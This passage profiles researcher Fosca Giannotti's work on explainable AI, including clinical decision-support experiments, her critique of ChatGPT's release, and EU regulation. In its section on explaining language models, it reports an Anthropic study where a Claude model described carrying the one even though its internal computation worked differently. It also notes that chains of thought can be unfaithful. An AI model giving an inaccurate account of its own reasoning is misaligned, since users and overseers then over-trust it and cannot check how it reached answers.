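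Panigutti and colleagues noted that people followed the explained advice more even though they disliked the explanation, and that this might be automation bias. Their experiment cannot show whether it was, because they used only patients for whom Doctor AI was right. People would have moved closer to the correct answer whether they understood the explanation or were merely impressed by it.

### How many people took part

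In a longer 2023 paper, *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues report the same experiment with 41 participants. The median weight of advice was 0.33 with an explanation and 0.12 without (p = 0.003), and the other measures again did not differ significantly. The paper repeats several comments from 2022, and both samples include one dietetic assistant and one ambulance call dispatcher, so the team probably added 13 people to the original 28 rather than testing a new group.

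According to the project's final report on CORDIS, more than 200 health professionals took part in experiments of this kind, but the report gives no breakdown and cites only the 2022 paper. The two papers on heart attacks cover at most 69 people, and only 41 if the samples overlap completely, so the total doesn't show that the heart attack result came from 200 professionals. The rest may have come from the project's studies of trust in AI for diagnosing skin lesions, which CORDIS lists among the project's publications.

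*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support and found that their samples were small, typically fewer than 25 clinicians.

### Whether decisions improve

In a later interview with the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, Giannotti said that her project's trials confirm that an explanation makes it easier for people to change or reaffirm their opinions. She concluded that explainable AI helps preserve and stimulate critical thinking.

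The published heart attack results support the claim about changing an opinion, at least when the advice is right, but not the claim about confirming one. A nurse who reads the explanation and decides that her first estimate was correct gets a weight of 0, the same as a nurse who ignores it. The formula divides by zero if her first estimate already matches the advice, and the team excluded two people in 2022 for this reason. Confirmation might have shown up as greater confidence, but explanations didn't affect confidence. A test of critical thinking would also need some bad advice for people to reject.

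Other researchers have found both benefits and dangers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which AI helped people judge texts. When the task was to spot deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably made people more accurate. But in *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) describe a "white box paradox", in which people trust wrong advice because it comes with a persuasive explanation.

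The largest recent synthesis covers 420 papers on people working with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that people with AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In 2024 they had found a similar pattern for mostly older kinds of AI, where people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two. If a hospital's AI is more accurate than its doctors, giving the doctors its advice may improve their decisions but still leave those decisions worse than the AI's.

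Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), which is encouraging for Giannotti. However, Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. They report the association only for gains over people alone, not for gains over the better of the person or the AI working alone.

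Giannotti herself has called for stricter tests, saying in 2021 that AI systems should go through trials with and without explanations before deployment. She also said that judging the quality of the overall decision is much harder than measuring how well an explainer matches a black box. *The individual and social dimensions of human-centered AI* (Giannotti and Pedreschi, 2023), a set of lecture slides, lists as an open challenge the need to assess the final decision and not only the tool "in isolation".

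For the heart attack system, such a trial would have to include patients for whom the prediction is wrong. It would measure the accuracy of the final estimates against what happened to the patients, and compare it with the accuracy of the clinicians and the AI working separately. Panigutti and colleagues write that they do not know whether explanations would have the same effect on trust when the advice is wrong. They redesigned the screen to reveal information gradually, but ten members of their own team, rather than clinicians, evaluated it. Participants had also asked how reliable the predictions were, and the new version still couldn't show this because Doctor AI gave no measure of its uncertainty.

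## Her views on generative AI, regulation and human-centred design

Giannotti wants trials to test whether people make better decisions with an AI system than without it. In a lecture in L'Aquila on 27 April 2023, she and Dino Pedreschi proposed a similar standard for intelligence, defining an intelligent system as one that helps people become more intelligent, individually and together, when they pursue complex goals.

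### What makes AI human-centred

In the lecture, the two speakers contrasted this definition with the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. They asked whether ChatGPT, then public for five months, was human-centred, and on their slides answered only that it is "surely human-like". Under their definition, the answer depends partly on how people use it. A student may learn to reason better by asking ChatGPT to find flaws in her argument, but probably won't by handing in its essay as her own.

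For individuals, the lecture presents explanation as the basic building block, but it also proposes systems that refer doubtful cases to a person. A bank's model might decide routine loan applications and pass the doubtful ones to a loan officer for her decision or a second opinion. The officer would need to know when the model tends to succeed and when it tends to fail.

The collective half of the definition rests on the claim that a crowd of intelligent agents is not necessarily intelligent. Giannotti gives an example in the KDD Lab's *Fosca Giannotti interview @ Workshops to design a Human Centered AI roadmap*. Online services learn from other customers what each person is likely to want, and so steer people towards friends and products very similar to those they already know. Each suggestion may please the person who gets it, but together they divide people into bubbles. A method like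 LORE would not reveal this problem, because it explains one recommendation at a time and the harm appears only across many.

The definition is easier to use as a goal for designers than as a measure of what machines can do. Under it, a program that solved a hard mathematical problem on its own would not count as intelligent unless people learned something from it, whereas a good textbook might count. The slides also include no method for measuring whether a person, let alone a society, has become more intelligent.

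### Her case against the release of ChatGPT

Giannotti gave her fullest account of generative AI in her interview with the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti. The interview is undated but is probably from late 2023 or early 2024, because she treats the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI as recent and says UNESCO issued its guidance on generative AI "last September".

The interviewer raised an argument by Guido Boella, an earlier guest in the series, that models learn from so much complex data that nobody can reconstruct their decisions any more. Giannotti replied by distinguishing two kinds of AI. Predictive systems choose between options, such as whether or not a mark on the skin is suspicious. She said their developers can and should know what data they learned from. If a system has seen only pale skin, for example, it may give bad advice about dark skin. Explainers can then supply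 reasons for each decision, and she thought researchers should "do well what we know how to do".

Generative systems learn from data to produce new examples that are plausible but not necessarily true. According to Giannotti, models such as ChatGPT were so complex that nobody could explain why they had produced a given output, and the companies behind them had no interest in opening them up. Someone could adapt ChatGPT into an expert on Dante, she said, but "we will never know the why" of what it told us. She concluded that it had been irresponsible to put such an unreliable technology on the market.

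She does not object to generative techniques as such. In her slides for a March 2024 talk, *Intelligenza Artificiale affidabile e centrata sulla persona*, she points out that counterfactual explanations of images depend on them. To show a dermatologist what would have changed a diagnosis, an explainer has to generate a picture of a skin lesion that does not exist.

Her division between predictive and generative AI has become harder to maintain. She expected doctors to use predictive systems, not ChatGPT, for the time being. But people increasingly use language models to support their judgement in complex tasks such as fact-checking, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes. A language model that labels a claim true or false generates text and chooses between options at the same time.

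### Seat belts and inevitability

Giannotti also rejected the idea that the big companies know best and that nobody can stop technology. Society had already made carmakers fit seat belts and catalytic converters, she said, and Europe could decide to keep an unreliable technology off its market. Italy had come close to doing this in spring 2023, when its data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month. The L'Aquila lecture took place the day before OpenAI restored the service, having added privacy information and an age check.

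The suspension and the comparison with cars both support setting conditions for a product more than banning it. Governments kept cars on the road and required parts that engineers already knew how to make. But nobody has yet built an equivalent part that makes a language model produce reliable explanations of its own output.

On the last slide of her March 2024 talk, Giannotti calls AI "the ineluctable revolution" and adds "not dystopia but possible utopia". This seems inconsistent with the interview, unless she means that AI will arrive regardless, but society can still choose its form.

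Giannotti also saw a danger that the public might not adopt generative AI because it was immature, and she thought people weren't mentioning this. It has not happened, and more than a billion people now use AI. She had argued that people need to trust a technology before they adopt it, and that explanations help create this trust. The spread of chatbots suggests that many people will use a system nobody can explain if they find it useful enough.

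Wide use does not settle whether the release was responsible. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) report that almost all leading language models still produce convincing falsehoods, which supports Giannotti's complaint about reliability. But she also acknowledged that the release had given new momentum to regulation and research, including on explainable AI.

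### How far researchers can explain language models

Work on explaining language models has two main branches. Local explainability covers why a model gave a particular answer, and mechanistic interpretability covers the computations inside it. Atakishiyev and colleagues consider both to be at an early stage.

Sun's thesis, which she submitted in July 2026, covers three types of local explanation:

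- **Highlights** mark the words in the input that mattered most. One way to find them is to delete or mask each word in turn and measure how much the output changes.
- **Natural language explanations** give the reasons in ordinary prose.
- **Chain-of-thought reasoning** consists of the steps that a model writes out before it answers.

Highlights are closest to the methods that Giannotti's group works on. In one of Sun's examples, a model checks a claim against evidence, and the words that matter most could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Scoring each word separately would not show that "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence, which helps support the verdict. Researchers therefore also score pairs and groups of words. They have adapted several older techniques, including LIME-style surrogates and the game-theoretic method behind SHAP, to models that write long answers.

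Giannotti still thinks that generative AI needs new explanation methods. In *AI Act, trasparenza ed explainable AI* (2025), Tramacere, Di Vece, Giannotti, Pedreschi and colleagues write that existing techniques do not fit generative AI "as is". Researchers have not yet agreed on what an explanation of a generated text or image should be. A counterfactual can show what would have changed a loan decision from "refuse" to "grant", but an essay has no single opposite outcome.

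Prose explanations and chains of thought are the easiest to read, but they may not be true. Sun distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility* (whether it makes sense to people), its *faithfulness* (whether it matches how the model reached its answer) and its *utility* (whether it helps people achieve their goals). A persuasive but unfaithful explanation can lead users to trust the model more than they should. Tramacere and colleagues make the same criticism of chains of thought, calling them a superficial solution.

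In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The study counts against Giannotti's claim that the companies have no interest in opening their models, although the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

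Measures of faithfulness may be unreliable, so developers can't simply use them to keep the faithful explanations and discard the rest. Sun's thesis includes a framework for checking the measures researchers use for chains of thought.

Giannotti's Dante expert would therefore be less mysterious today than she predicted. It could retrieve and cite passages from Dante scholarship, which would partly meet her demand for control over sources. Highlights could indicate which passages had influenced the answer. But nobody could yet explain completely why the model wrote what it did and show that the explanation was faithful.

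### Whether tests can take the place of explanations

Some people would reply that a complete account is unnecessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it did. A hospital could similarly test a language model on thousands of past cases, compare its diagnoses with what later happened to the patients, and use it if it made fewer mistakes than the staff. Rejecting the more accurate system because its diagnoses can't be explained would then harm patients. A measured error rate may also be a better guide to how far to rely on a system than a plausible but wrong explanation.

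This argument is strong when the test cases resemble those the system will handle later, but weaker for general-purpose models, because people can ask them almost anything. Tramacere and colleagues point out that the behaviour of such models is hard to anticipate because they are complex and trained on so much data. Companies also update their models, so a test of last year's version may not apply to this year's. An explanation can sometimes expose a fault that a test has missed, as with the image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

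Good test results can justify using a system, but a person who wants to contest a decision needs the reasons for it. If a bank tells the clerk it refused in LORE's example that its model is right 95% of the time, she still doesn't know whether her case is among the 5% it gets wrong, or what she could change. Giannotti wants both trials before deployment and explanations afterwards.

### Rules for generative models

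In November 2023, while EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act, Giannotti was the first individual signatory of an open letter to the Italian government, the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. The signatories asked for binding rules on the large models that other companies use to build products.

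Its main argument is economic. If the Act regulated only finished products, small European companies would bear full responsibility for models they had not built and could not inspect. Rules for model developers would make them supply the information everyone further down the chain needs. The signatories thought voluntary codes of conduct had already proved insufficient, because nobody can be punished for breaking them.

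Since August 2025, the final Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. These requirements meet much of the letter's request, but they do not oblige anyone to explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

The Act's demands about explanation mostly concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit. Tramacere and colleagues pick out three articles:

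- **Article 13** requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can supervise. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and ignore its output.
- **Article 86** lets people affected by certain high-risk systems ask the organisation using the system for an explanation. It does not cover medical systems.

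The team calls Article 86 a limited remedy that depends on the other two. A bank can't explain a refusal properly if the company that sold it the model never documented how the model works. Tramacere and colleagues add that explaining a decision doesn't justify it. A bank might explain clearly that its model rejected an applicant because of her ethnicity, and the decision would still be illegal.

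The EU has since postponed these duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. Until then, the GDPR still gives the refused applicant a right to an explanation, but the provider's duty to design a system that can supply one will not yet apply. In the United States, President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Giannotti had cited both the order and the AI Act as evidence that governments were taking the risks seriously. Her claim that society can set conditions for technology still stands, but governments have been less consistent in doing so than her examples suggested.

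The "existential risks" described in the letter are risks to democracy, science and work. Giannotti does not appear to have commented individually on people losing control of AI or on catastrophic risk, although she and Tramacere note in their article that the EU's code of practice links models' ability to reason about themselves to loss of human control.

### Her part in European research and policy

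According to its final report on CORDIS, Giannotti's ERC project helped establish requirements for explainable AI in systems that the Act covers. Tramacere and colleagues describe the "reciprocal influence" of the research field and the law. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the field, and neither identifies a provision that the project changed.

Giannotti has been Italy's delegate for Cluster 4 of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, since February 2020, according to her Scuola Normale Superiore profile. The cluster covers digital technology, industry and space. She is also deputy director of SoBigData++, a shared European infrastructure for researchers who study society through large datasets. In October 2023 she was on the programme of a public debate about transparent and responsible generative AI, which the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna (2023) announced as a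 joint event with her ERC project. The other invited speakers included legislators, European Commission officials and artists.

Her documented contribution to the Humane-AI project, which planned a European roadmap for human-centred AI, is the interview about bubbles. She told the project she wanted AI that always offers an understandable explanation, in language suited to the person receiving it. At a later workshop on human-centred AI, where she represented the Scuola Normale Superiore, she spoke about collaboration between people and AI and joined a round table of work-package leaders on generative AI and the AI Act. Her institute also belonged to TAILOR, a European network on trustworthy AI that began in 2020, but CNR's *TAILOR* page lists Umberto Straccia as the institute's project manager.

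Some of her recent work concerns AI's wider effects on society. She helped organise *AILS2025* (2025), a workshop in Pisa on AI and labour, and on whether sustainable digital societies are "attainable for all". In their introduction to a journal issue on trustworthy AI, Giannotti and Francesca Pratesi (2025) follow the EU's expert group in writing that such systems must be lawful, ethical and robust, and that none of these qualities is enough without the others.

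### The encyclical and the "ecology of knowledge"

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. At its presentation on 25 May, Parolin (2026) said in *Discorso di apertura* that it treats AI as an epochal turning point. Giannotti discussed the encyclical in a video interview with Luca Carra for the Italian science magazine *Scienza in rete*.

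In *Cosa ci dice sull'IA l'enciclica "Magnifica Humanitas"*, Carra reports that Giannotti covered the risks of large language models, the importance of regulation and education, and an "ecology of knowledge" that would lead to more sustainable and varied kinds of AI. The summary doesn't separate Giannotti's opinions from the Pope's, so "ecology of knowledge" may not be her phrase.

In March 2024, Giannotti warned that generative models absorb the biases and values of their training data, which come mostly from the global North and are largely in English and Chinese. She also raised the problem of "autophagy", in which models are trained on text generated by other models because nobody can reliably distinguish it from human writing. As one remedy, she suggested watermarking, which hides a signal in generated content so that software can recognise it.

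Education matters here because people who already know how to question a chatbot get more from it. In her slides, she describes writing good prompts as a skill that requires critical sense, and warns that generative AI could widen the gap in access to knowledge between rich and poor countries, and between social classes within them. Some people would then become more intelligent with AI while others fell behind, an outcome that would not meet the collective half of the definition she and Pedreschi had proposed in L'Aquila.
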